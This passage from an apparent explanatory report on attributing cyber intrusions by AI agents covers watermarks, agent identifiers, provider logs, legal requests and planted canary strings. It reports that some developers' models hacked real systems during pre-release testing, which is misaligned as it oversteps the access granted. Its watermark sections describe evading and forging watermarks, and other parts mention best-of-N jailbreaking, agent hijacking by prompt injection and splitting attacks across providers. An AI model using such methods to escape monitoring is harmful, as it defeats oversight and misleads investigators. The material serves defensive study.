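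A watermark that uses one key for all customers identifies the provider but not the customer. A provider could give each account its own key, but it would then have to test a suspicious text against every key, and each test adds another chance of a false match. With a million accounts, keeping the overall risk of a false match at three in 100,000 would require a z-score of about 6.5. If 65% of the tokens are favoured ones, reaching that score takes roughly 470 tokens.

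### Why code and commands are hard to mark

Code offers fewer free choices than prose. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite a standard line that adds up a list of numbers, which a person and a model would write in nearly the same way after the first few symbols. A weak watermark has almost no effect on such a line, and a strong one can force a wrong symbol that breaks the program. Shell commands are at least as constrained. The command for listing a folder, for example, has one usual name and a few usual options.

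Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, measured the damage on three sets of Python problems, using the code-writing model StarCoder. They also tested their own method, SWEET, which marks only the tokens where the model is unsure what to write next. The table shows how many problems the model solved on the first try when each watermark was strong enough to reach an AUROC of about 0.9 or more:

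| Problem set | No watermark | Standard watermark | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

At these settings SWEET detected between 55% and 84% of the watermarked programs and wrongly flagged just under 5% of human-written ones. That error rate might be tolerable for checking homework, but a security team that tested every script on its network would mostly be investigating code written by its own programmers.

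The human-written solutions to these problems averaged only 57 tokens. Longer programs give the detector more tokens to count. When the task was to write a whole class, a larger unit of code, SWEET detected 92% of the marked programs at the same error limit. An attack tool of several hundred lines might therefore carry a detectable watermark even though the command that launches it does not.

SWEET has two weaknesses that matter in an intrusion. Variable names hold much of the watermark because they are among the few things a model can choose freely, and renaming all of them lowered the AUROC to about 0.8. Detection also requires estimating where the model's predictions were uncertain, which takes the model itself or a similar one, and preferably the original prompt. A victim has no copy of the prompt and may not know which model to try. With generic prompts instead of the original, SWEET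 worked less well but still better than the standard watermark.

### What reaches the victim

A watermark can help the victim only if the marked text reaches them, and most of what an attacking agent writes passes only between the model provider and the agent's harness. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the victim sees only requests and commands, and that some of those requests come from scanners and contain no text written by the model.

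Defenders do sometimes receive longer text, such as a phishing email, a ransom note or an uploaded script. The 80-page account of weaknesses from Unit 42's ransomware case would have had far more tokens than the test needs. A defender can also ask the agent for prose. Shibboleth's decoys require log entries of at least 80 characters, or about 20 tokens, so nine different entries of that length might be enough if the attacker's model added a watermark as strong as the one in the example.

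### Marking an agent's choice of actions

Because victims see an agent's actions more often than its prose, some researchers have tried to put the watermark in the actions. *Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated social network. In each round, the model gave a probability for each of six actions, such as liking, sharing or downloading a post. The watermark key and the round number determined which three actions to favour. The software raised the probabilities of those three, then picked one of the six at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

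The researchers ran agents with six personalities for 50 rounds, twice with the watermark and twice without. With the watermark, the agents made 39 to 42 favoured choices out of 50, compared with 25 expected by chance, which gives z-scores between 3.96 and 4.81. Without it, the z-score never exceeded 1.41, below the threshold of 2.

The gap is clear, but it probably required a strong boost. If all six options start out equally likely, the smallest boost the researchers allowed, 50%, produces only about 30 favoured choices and a z of 1.4.

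The unmarked runs also raise a doubt about false alarms. All 12 had at least 25 favoured choices, although nearly half should have had fewer. Perhaps the agents already tended to prefer some of the favoured options. The formula assumes that an unmarked agent has no such preferences, so an agent's ordinary habits could trigger a false alarm. Even if the formula were right, 12 runs without a false alarm are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%.

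#### Keeping the agent's success rate

A watermark that pushes an agent towards particular choices can make it worse at its job. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such watermark reduced success on simulated household tasks from 89.5% to 78.8%. With the paper's own method, success was 89.3%.

AgentMark embeds an identifier by controlling the random draw between an agent's options, without changing their probabilities. Suppose the model gives two options equal probability. A coin flip generated from a secret key decides which option stands for 0 and which for 1, and the agent takes the one that matches the next bit of its identifier. Anyone with the key can read that bit from the agent's choice, which to others looks like part of an ordinary even split. The full method also handles more options with unequal probabilities.

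On tasks that involved calling software tools, each step carried 0.49 bits on average. Identifying one account among a million takes 20 bits, and another 20 would keep chance matches down to about one in a million. An agent would need about 82 steps to carry all 40 bits. Tom's agent made 212 calls to its model, so it would have run long enough.

The retailer still could not have read the number, because a victim has only the commands that result from the agent's choices. AgentMark's detector needs the key, the choices themselves, the list of probabilities at each step and a record of what the agent was looking at, all of which the agent's operator could keep. When the researchers reworded that record without changing its meaning, the detector recovered the right bits in only 17% of steps.

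#### Missing actions

A victim's log also omits whatever the agent does on other networks. This is a serious problem for Agent Guide because its favoured options depend on the round number. If the log lacks the fifth action, the detector checks the sixth against the list for the fifth, and every later check uses the wrong list too.

*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeqWM, which avoids this by making the favoured options depend on the agent's last three actions. The detector can then start anywhere in the log, and a missing action spoils at most four checks. SeqWM passed a significance threshold of 0.01 in all nine combinations of three small models and three sets of tasks, though only narrowly in one. Agent Guide did not meet the threshold in any of them.

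SeqWM is also less likely to mistake an agent's habits for a watermark. Its detector scores the same log with the real key and with 1,000 wrong ones. If the agent favors certain actions, the wrong keys will tend to give high scores too, so only an unusually high score for the real key counts as evidence. With 1,000 wrong keys, the strongest possible result is about a one in 1,000 chance that an unmarked log would score as high. Traffic like Palisade's would need many more keys, which takes only more computing time.

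All of this requires knowing which options the agent had at each step. That is easy in a simulation with a fixed list of actions, but an intruder at a command line has no such list. A defender would first have to sort the commands into types, such as "search for passwords" or "list users", the same way the agent's software did.

A more basic obstacle to using these methods against attackers is that they control the harness, the software that runs the agent, chooses its actions and adds the watermark. Someone using his own copy of Hermes Agent would have to install the watermark himself. A company that makes both a model and a harness, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, could build one in, but an attacker could switch to a different harness.

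### Which companies use watermarks, and who can check for them

Google's SynthID-Text is the best-documented text watermark in commercial use. Google evaluated it in a live trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, according to An and colleagues. AgentMark combined SynthID-Text with its own action watermark, and the detector still recognised the text in 96.6% of cases on the tool-use tasks.

A trial on chatbot responses doesn't show that Google marks the commands and code Gemini writes for other companies' agents. None of the investigators of the intrusions described so far reported finding any watermark.

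Checking for a watermark usually requires the secret key, so a victim with a suspicious script would have to send it to the provider or use a detector the provider runs. With many possible providers, the victim might have to ask each one. *VOW* (2026) reports that California requires large providers to offer a free public detector for images, video and audio. The rule does not cover text, so it gives victims no way to check a script.

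Providers have a reason to limit access to the detector, because an attacker who could use it freely could keep changing a script until the watermark disappeared. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend watching for people who submit many slight variations of one text.

Some schemes avoid a shared secret by using one key to add the watermark and a different, public key to detect it. In others, the provider runs the test and proves that it did so honestly. *VOW* notes that one such scheme, PVMark, treats the text as public, which would be a problem for a victim whose captured script contains the victim's passwords.

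### Editing, forgery and open-weight models

A long text with a strong watermark can survive a good deal of editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all favoured by the watermark. An attacker who knows the key changes 200 of them in the most damaging way, and each change also spoils the next token, leaving 600 favoured tokens and a z-score of 6.3.

The 200-token text from the earlier example is much more fragile. If an attacker without the key replaces 20 scattered tokens, those 20 and the token after each are favoured only at the chance rate. The expected number of favoured tokens falls from 130 to 124, and z falls to 3.4, below the threshold. An attacker can also have another model reword the whole text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that this would lower its quality, since anyone with an equally good unmarked model would have used it in the first place.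 This argument is weaker now that capable open-weight models are easy to get.

Forgery is more dangerous for attribution because it can direct blame at the wrong company. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which an attacker learned the approximate rules of a text watermark by querying the marked model, then produced fake marked text. The attack cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. The paper warns that someone who collects enough of an agent's actions might learn to imitate an action watermark in the same way.

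An attacker may not need to learn a watermark's rules to misuse it. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "piggyback spoofing", in which someone changes a crucial part of a marked text but leaves the watermark detectable. For example, a person could ask a model for a harmless backup script and then change the address it sends the files to. The watermark would correctly identify the model that wrote most of the script, but the model's provider would seem to have supplied a tool for stealing data.

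Feng and colleagues add two watermarks to every token, one that survives editing and one that breaks easily. If the detector finds only the durable one, it reports that someone has tampered with the text. This doesn't help if the attacker uses a watermarked script exactly as the model wrote it. Several people may have passed the script along, and the watermark doesn't identify who ran it.

*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) reports a defence that makes an action watermark much harder to forge, though it doesn't stop attacks that copy marked behaviour. The paper describes watermarks as "provenance signals, not authentication infrastructure". That seems the right way to treat them in an investigation. A match is a good reason to ask a provider to check its records, but weak grounds for accusing a customer.

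Attackers can avoid watermarks by using open-weight models. The watermarks described here are added while the model is choosing its words or actions, so anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave them out. A company that serves an open-weight model can add a watermark, but its customers can switch to a company that doesn't. An and colleagues also note that a model trained on another model's watermarked output can inherit the watermark. A script written by such a model might then lead investigators to a provider that had no part in the attack.

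### Agent identifiers

Unlike watermarks, which are hidden, agent identifiers work like number plates. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks, require an identifier from every outside agent that uses their systems. Each agent would carry a lasting number and details such as its model, its permissions and the people or organisations responsible for it. A registry would issue the numbers and record which are still valid.

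In one hypothetical example, a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer. The agent presents a signed token, a small digital document that names the hospital, the employee who authorised the agent and the one task it may do. The insurer checks the signature and the registry, then lets the agent in. When the agent also requests a patient's past insurance records, the insurer can see that this is outside the agent's permissions. It blocks the agent and contacts the hospital, which finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

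In this example the identifier solves much of the attribution problem, because the insurer knows at once which organisation runs the agent and whom to call. But that works because the agent was legitimate and its operator wanted it to be identifiable.

#### How a site checks a signature

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a request, the operator's software condenses it into a number, called a digest, and uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature. The receiving site calculates the digest for itself, applies the public key to the signature and checks that the two results match.

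An example with very small numbers shows how this works in RSA, a long-established signature method. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the digest is 4.

1. The operator's software raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, and this is the signature.
2. The site raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, which matches the digest.
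3. If someone alters the request on the way and its digest becomes 5, the site still gets 4 from the signature and rejects the request.

With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key from the public one. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes that impractical. The signed part should also include the destination and an expiry time, since otherwise someone who intercepted a request could send it again later or to another site.

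Web Bot Auth, a protocol from Cloudflare, adds signatures to web requests. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, it lets a site verify which operator is responsible for an agent but doesn't distinguish between that operator's agents. If one of a company's thousand agents misbehaved, the site could identify the company but would need other records to identify the agent.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the private key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that everything in it is true. If a token names a model, the site is relying on the word of whoever issued the token, much as Shibboleth relies on a declared name. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that proving what software an agent is running remains an open research problem, partly because an agent's behaviour keeps changing as it calls tools and starts other agents.

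### Sorting the agents that identify themselves

Attackers won't volunteer an identifier that leads back to them, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect most agents on attackers' own models to have none. The benefit comes from setting aside the agents that do identify themselves. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 visits from agents in a day, of which ten are attacks by agents without identifiers:

| Legitimate agents with identifiers | Visits without an identifier | Share of those that are attacks |
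|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4,006 | 0.25% |
| 90% | 1,009 | 1% |
| 99% | 110 | 9% |

At 60% adoption, the bank has less than half as much unidentified traffic to examine, but almost all of it is still harmless. Near-universal adoption would be far more valuable because investigators could then examine every unidentified visit. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say the benefits begin when a plurality of agents have identifiers, but judging by the table, the early benefits would be modest, at least for finding attackers whose agents have none.

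These figures also hold only if the bank can tell which visitors are agents. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser may look like a person, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that it has no straightforward way to present a token. A bank can't treat every visitor without an identifier as suspicious, since that would include its human customers.

Identifiers would have done little to reveal the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The agents sent many of their requests through a hijacked machine and other companies' services, where nothing would have made them attach OpenAI's signature.

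#### Stolen credentials

An attacker can get a valid identifier by stealing a private key or a token, or by hijacking an agent that already has one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite the s1ngularity campaign of 2025, in which attackers used malicious prompts to make other people's agents help steal credentials. If a defender let identified agents through without further checks, such an attacker would have an easier way in than before.

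The registry can cancel a stolen identifier, but only after someone notices the theft. Until then, the bank has to watch for behaviour that doesn't fit, such as a claims agent that suddenly makes hundreds of requests at night. This is easier when an agent keeps the same identifier, because the bank can learn what that agent normally does. Attackers can respond by changing identifiers frequently, as they already do with network addresses. They might also attack the registry, and a central one that everyone relies on would be an especially attractive target.

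#### Privacy

An identifier that reveals more is more useful to investigators but also exposes more about ordinary users. The hospital's token, for example, contains an employee's name. A record of which agents a company uses, and which other agents they start, could reveal its suppliers and how it does business. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that keeping such records for later investigations may conflict with the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold.

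One remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The hospital's agent could prove that it has permission to submit claims without naming the employee who gave it. Few organisations use the method for this purpose, and it would add to the cost. Investigators would also need some way to recover the name after a crime, or the identifier would be much less useful for attribution.

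#### Adoption

Identifiers are useful only if agents carry them and the sites they visit can read them, so neither side gains much by adopting them first. Dozens of incompatible formats also exist, with no clear leader. To get adoption started, Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or subsidise identifiers in critical infrastructure, beginning with health care and finance. These sectors expect to deal with many agents and already follow detailed security rules. US health regulations, for example, require a unique name or number for each person who uses a health-care computer system, and regulators could extend that rule to agents.

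Starting with hospitals and banks makes sense because they can insist on identifiers from the organisations that want to connect to them. A public website has less leverage and may lose visitors if it turns unidentified agents away. Palisade's honeypot and the n8n servers in Unit 42's case accepted connections from anyone on the internet, so a rule for hospitals and banks would not have affected them.

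## Provider logs and how outside responders could use them

An attacker won't volunteer an agent identifier, but if his agent runs on a hosted model, he has to send the model provider his prompts and the results of his commands. Anthropic found GTG-1002 in such records. A victim, a security firm or the police can use them only if they identify the provider and contact it before it deletes the records.

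### What the logs contain and how long they last

Providers treat content, meaning prompts and responses, differently from data about the account. Anthropic's report on government requests defines non-content data to include basic account information such as a user's name and email address. OpenAI's developer documentation also lists billing information and usage statistics. Tool calls count as content because the model's responses contain the commands and the next prompts contain the results.

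Providers keep most content for a month or two. The table gives the standard retention periods for software that calls a model directly. They come from OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the equivalent page for Google Cloud, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Bedrock is Amazon's service for renting other companies' models.

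| Service | Content kept | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Google's Gemini | Prompts, context and responses | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts under investigation after a classifier alert | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, the strongest Claude and GPT models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
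| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Traffic that a classifier flags | Up to 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

A provider that already suspects a customer may keep the evidence much longer. Anthropic keeps content that its classifiers flag for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. An outside complaint is most useful when the classifiers missed the intrusion, but those are the cases in which the provider deletes the records soonest.

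A victim can't count on the full 30 days either. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that, by default, the company keeps conversation content from direct API calls only for its most capable models. Its page for business customers states that content is deleted "within 30 days" for all models. Both can be true if Anthropic deletes much of the content before the 30 days are up.

Providers keep content from some products longer because customers want them to. Anthropic stores Claude Code session transcripts for six years by default when a business can retrieve them through Anthropic's compliance service. An attacker is unlikely to choose that arrangement, but an employee whose agent has been hijacked might be using it. On consumer accounts, the user can delete a conversation, and Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* to remove it from back-end storage within 30 days.

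### Zero retention

Some businesses arrange for zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the response, and OpenAI leaves them out of its abuse logs. The provider still keeps account and billing data. It might be able to tell that Tom's account was active for fifty minutes after two in the morning, but not what it was used for.

Anthropic and OpenAI grant zero retention to business customers on request, so an attacker with a new account would have trouble getting it. Even under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers to investigate severe risks, and may then store and read what its classifiers flag, but it must first notify the customer in writing, which would warn an attacker.

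In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default on its strongest models, which it calls covered models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that it made the change because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, someone rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times, hoping that one version gets past the model's safeguards. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of reviewers can open flagged ones. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each time they do.

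Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", particularly if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI did not follow. Anthropic has since softened its position with a temporary exemption for eligible customers, who will later be able to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, according to its *Covered Models*.

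OpenAI's alternative is Private Safety Processing, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer holds. When the system flags content, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert, and its staff can't read the content.

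That may be enough for OpenAI to suspend an account, but it is of little use to an outside investigator. OpenAI couldn't search the prompts for a victim's data, and the customer would decide what to hand over. An attacker would refuse. But if the attacker had stolen a key from an honest company, that company would have its own copy of the prompts and a good reason to share them.

### Clouds and resellers

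A model's developer may have no record of an attack that used the model. AWS keeps any data that Bedrock retains and does not share it with the models' developers. Its abuse-detection page lists only Fable 5 and 5.1 among the Claude models whose traffic it stores. So if an attacker bought access to Claude Opus 5 through Amazon, a victim who correctly identified the model and asked Anthropic for help might learn nothing. Amazon might have the attacker's account details but no prompts.

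Customers can also choose a Bedrock setting that, according to AWS, keeps requests and responses out of durable storage. With this setting on, Bedrock blocks any model that requires retention.

Anthropic's and Google's documents conflict over who holds the data on Google Cloud. Anthropic writes that retained data from its covered models stays in Google's environment. Google writes that customers who want Claude Fable 5 must allow Google to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the contract that covers such models, allows storage for up to 60 days, twice the period on the help page. Until the companies resolve this conflict, an investigator should ask both to preserve their records.

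If the attacker used a shadow API, an investigator would also need the seller's records, if there are any, to pick out one customer.

### Asking a provider to look

A victim's quickest step is to write to the provider's abuse or security contact. OpenAI reserves the right to keep logs beyond 30 days when reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm, and Anthropic does so when it needs them to enforce its usage policy. A credible report could therefore lead the provider to keep the logs, search its own records and ban the account. The provider would not normally tell the victim whose account it was.

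Tips from outsiders sometimes lead a provider to an account. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Russian-speaking user who produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The research project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic, which began an internal review and removed the account. The researchers already knew a good deal about the people and outlets involved, whereas a retailer with an unexplained login at 2 a.m. would have much less information to give a provider.

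#### Police requests

Obtaining the records themselves usually requires legal process. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires US authorities to provide a subpoena, court order or equivalent for account data, and a warrant or equivalent for prompts and responses. Foreign police may have to go through their own government and a legal assistance treaty, which often takes longer than the logs are kept. Requests about users in most of Europe go to OpenAI's Irish company under Irish law.

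US investigators can send OpenAI a preservation request, which obliges it to keep existing records for 90 days and can be renewed for another 90. Suppose Tom broke in on 1 March and the retailer noticed on 20 March. OpenAI could delete the prompts by 31 March. If the police send a preservation request on 25 March, they have until 23 June to get a warrant, or 21 September with the extension. If the retailer spends two weeks on its own investigation before calling the police, the prompts may already have been deleted.

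OpenAI can disclose data without legal process in an emergency, but only to prevent death or serious physical injury. An attack on a hospital's systems might qualify, but the theft of a retailer's customer list would not. OpenAI also notifies users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids it or circumstances are exceptional, so investigators who don't want to alert a suspect should ask a court to forbid the notification.

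Anthropic similarly requires valid legal process from governments, except in emergencies, and normally notifies the user. Police apply by email, according to Anthropic's *Law Enforcement Requests*.

#### Civil requests

A victim can also seek logs through a civil court without involving the police. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas and orders from the state court in Santa Clara or the federal court for Northern California, according to its guide to civil requests. People elsewhere in the United States can first have their own court's order recognised in California. OpenAI again notifies the user where it legally can.

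Both routes require the applicant to identify the account. The police policy asks for enough information to do so "unambiguously". The civil guide suggests an email address and says that names, phone numbers or network addresses alone may not be enough. But an intrusion victim usually wants the log because it doesn't know which account was used.

The number of government requests to OpenAI is rising but still small for a company with more than a billion weekly users. In its report for the second half of 2025, OpenAI counted 224 requests for account data, 75 for content and ten emergency requests. It disclosed data in 65% of the account data cases, 83% of the content cases and one of the emergency cases. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for account data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. These totals cover every kind of investigation.

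Providers act on their own findings far more often. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the same six months. Those bans cover many kinds of violations, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and banning an account does not inform a victim.

### A string planted for the provider to find

The victim could solve the identification problem by giving the provider something distinctive to search for. The following procedure is an inference from how harnesses and provider logs work, and none of the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or AWS policies described above includes it.

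1. The retailer puts a file called "migration-notes" on its database server. The file contains a random string of 20 letters and digits that the retailer has never used anywhere else.
2. In its 150th call to the model, Tom's agent decides to read the file. The harness does so and sends the contents to the model with call 151.
3. The harness sends the whole conversation again each time, so the string also appears in every later call. By the end, 62 of the 212 calls contain it, unless the harness shortened the conversation along the way.
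4. The retailer's log shows that someone opened the file at 2.35 a.m. The retailer gives the provider the string and the time, and the provider searches its logs and finds Tom's account.

A chance match is practically impossible, because there are about 10<sup>31</sup> strings of 20 lower-case letters and digits. Even if the provider's logs contained a quadrillion places where such a string could begin, the chance of finding this one by accident would be less than one in a quadrillion.

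The credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face both found served the same purpose by chance. A victim could prepare for the comparison by planting a string in a file. Unlike a fingerprint, the string doesn't depend on the model's style, and the agent only has to read the file, whereas Palisade's test relied on the agent obeying an instruction.

An agent that copies a whole folder to the attacker's server without displaying the files never sends their contents to the model. A harness that masks passwords might remove a string that resembles one, so the retailer should make the string look like an ordinary reference number. The search also finds nothing if the provider keeps no content or has already deleted it. A victim who doesn't know which model the agent used would have to ask several providers.

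#### Innocent matches

Searching for the string identifies the account whose prompts contained it, but that account may not belong to the intruder. One of the retailer's employees might have asked an AI assistant to summarise the folder. A criminal who bought the stolen data might have run it through a model weeks later. Investigators are another likely source of matches. Hugging Face tried to analyse its intruder's log with hosted models, so a search for any string in that log would have matched Hugging Face's own account.

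Timing helps separate these cases. Finding the string in a prompt is strong evidence of a connection to the intrusion if it first appears there seconds after the retailer's log shows someone opening the file, but not if it first appears three weeks later.

People could also abuse such a search. A company trying to identify a whistleblower might plant a different string in each copy of an embarrassing memo and ask a provider which account had pasted one in. A provider could reduce this risk by requiring evidence of an intrusion and telling the requester only whether it found a match. It could ban the account and preserve the log, and release the customer's identity only to someone with a court order. The provider would still be searching the conversations of millions of customers on a stranger's behalf, and many customers would dislike that even if no person read the results.

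### Comparing prompts without revealing them

An attacker who uses several services leaves related prompts in each of them. The services could look for matches by sharing suspicious prompts, but these may contain a victim's passwords or an innocent customer's business plans. An ordinary hash, which condenses a text into a short code, hides the contents but changes completely if the attacker alters one letter.

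BinaryShield is a system for sharing fingerprints of text, which protect privacy better than the text would and still allow approximate matching. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as working on prompt injections that a service has already flagged.

One way to build such a fingerprint starts with a model that turns a prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The service records a 1 for each positive number and a 0 for each negative one, then flips some of these bits at random so that nobody can be sure of any one of them. If each fingerprint has 256 bits and each service flips 10% of them, two services that receive the same prompt will disagree on about 18% of the bits, or 46. For unrelated prompts, they will disagree on about half, or 128. The services can therefore recognise a match without exchanging the prompts. Flipping more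 bits improves privacy but makes matches harder to recognise, and someone who can guess the prompt can still fingerprint the guess and compare.

Park and colleagues' method compares whole sessions instead of single prompts, and scores each pair by how similar they are. It is for an organisation that runs several AI agents behind a shared gateway, where one attacker may send malicious instructions to a coding agent, a customer-service agent and a data-analysis agent at different times. The gateway records the prompts and the order and timing of tool calls.

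In a test built mostly from harmless traffic, the method scored a pair of sessions from the same campaign higher than an unrelated pair 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors designed to judge one session at a time did little better than guessing. The method's scores came entirely from wording and patterns of tool use, and it gave no weight to timing, which was the most useful clue in the browsing experiments.

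The method would be less useful between large providers because unrelated pairs of sessions would far outnumber related ones. A thousand sessions make 499,500 pairs, and a campaign of ten sessions accounts for only 45 of them. If the method wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, it would produce about 5,000 false links. An investigator could use the scores to choose which sessions to examine first, but not to accuse anyone. The researchers tested attacks on agents rather than intrusions by agents, and they did not test an attacker who could see the scores and adjust.

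### What Anthropic found in its logs

Anthropic's September report shows what a provider can learn from its own records. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and its case studies include nine influence operations and six named groups involved in hacking. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so the numbers don't measure how common misuse is.

| Group | Anthropic's description | Reported scale |
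|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Data from roughly 200 customers of one software company, among other thefts |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
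| GTG-50021 | Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking sellers of fake Claude access | Not given |
| GTG-50029 | French-speaking activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered |

The report gives outsiders more to search for than Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 did. It includes network addresses, domains, Telegram group identifiers and malware names. Some of these will soon stop being useful. GTG-20006 used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, to rebuild it until it was no longer detected.

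Provider logs may also help identify operators. Anthropic identified two members of GTG-10007 as computing undergraduates in Hunan province, one of whom had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. It doesn't explain how it learned this, but people often ask the same chatbot for help with their work and their job applications, so the details may have come from their chats. Such evidence could help investigators link an account to a person, which indicators in a victim's network rarely do. Honest customers also include personal details in their prompts, which is why they worry about who can read them.

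None of the hackers in the report used the covered models. Anthropic caught them using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, for which customers can still arrange zero retention. The report gives no example of an intrusion that Anthropic detected because of the new rule. This doesn't show that compulsory retention is unnecessary, because the strongest models have extra safeguards that may have kept these groups away.

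OpenAI and Google also publish threat reports, and one of Google's documented PROMPTFLUX. All such reports depend on what a company notices and chooses to disclose.

#### Stolen keys

Several of these groups used other people's accounts. A program connects to a hosted model with an API key, a long password that identifies the paying customer. Companies often leave these keys in public code by mistake. Anthropic writes that a stolen key gives an attacker free computing, something to sell, and cover, because the logs record the attacker's activity under the rightful owner's account.

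GTG-50029 ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Its software switched between the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners'. GTG-50014 took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. If that retailer had persuaded Anthropic to search for a planted string, the search would have led to the key's owner, who was another victim.

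The key's owner can often help an investigation, for example by checking where the key was stored and which requests came from unfamiliar addresses. A provider that published the owner's name, or cut off its service without asking, could seriously harm a company that had already suffered a theft.

#### Intrusions by the developers' own models

Developers also have logs of the agents they test. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Axios doesn't report whether the owners of those systems had noticed. Any who hadn't would have depended on the developers to search old test records and notify them. Both companies disclosed the hacks only after another company's agents had made news.

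### Attacks divided between providers

Provider logs are most useful when one provider has the whole record, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that attackers will increasingly divide their work among providers so that no single provider's log is enough to recognise an attack.

In an experiment by Jones and colleagues on writing malicious code, Llama 70B or Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded in about 3% of attempts, but an attacker who divided the work between them succeeded in 43%. Those are old models, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap. Real attackers have also divided work between models. In a campaign against FortiGate security devices, they used DeepSeek for the simpler reconnaissance and Claude to assess vulnerabilities and run attack tools.

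Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is an Agent Security Alert Standard, a common format for threat reports from companies that provide models and other services for agents. They want an industry consortium or an independent standards body to develop it. With a common format, a recipient's software could compare reports automatically. For instance, one provider might report that an account was scanning a retailer's domain, and another that an account was writing an exploit for a server on that domain. Neither report would be alarming by itself, but the software could match them by domain.

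The second is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, a permanent international body that would collect and analyse such signals from model providers, cloud platforms and others, and coordinate action against attackers. It would be modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, through which companies share signs of online fraud. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want it to span industries and borders because existing institutions tend to serve a single sector or country, whereas agents could attack many sectors at once.

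They also cite research suggesting that small improvements in detection can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. For example, an agent that needs 20 attempts to get through a network, with a 5% chance of detection on each, goes undetected 36% of the time. If the chance of detection on each attempt rises to 10%, the agent goes undetected only 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that detection on each attempt is independent of the others, which is optimistic because a method that misses an agent once will often miss it again.

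The exchange would have to overcome providers' commercial reasons for not sharing. A detailed alert may reveal a customer's business, admit that the provider's safeguards failed, or show competitors and attackers how its detectors work. Anthropic cited its information-sharing agreements when it kept the GTG-1002 indicators private, so companies do share under the right conditions, but small victims tend to be outside such agreements. Wrong alerts would also spread, and one provider's mistaken suspicion could make a legitimate security tester lose access to every model at once. The exchange would need a way for customers to appeal and for providers to withdraw an alert.

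### What the law requires providers to report

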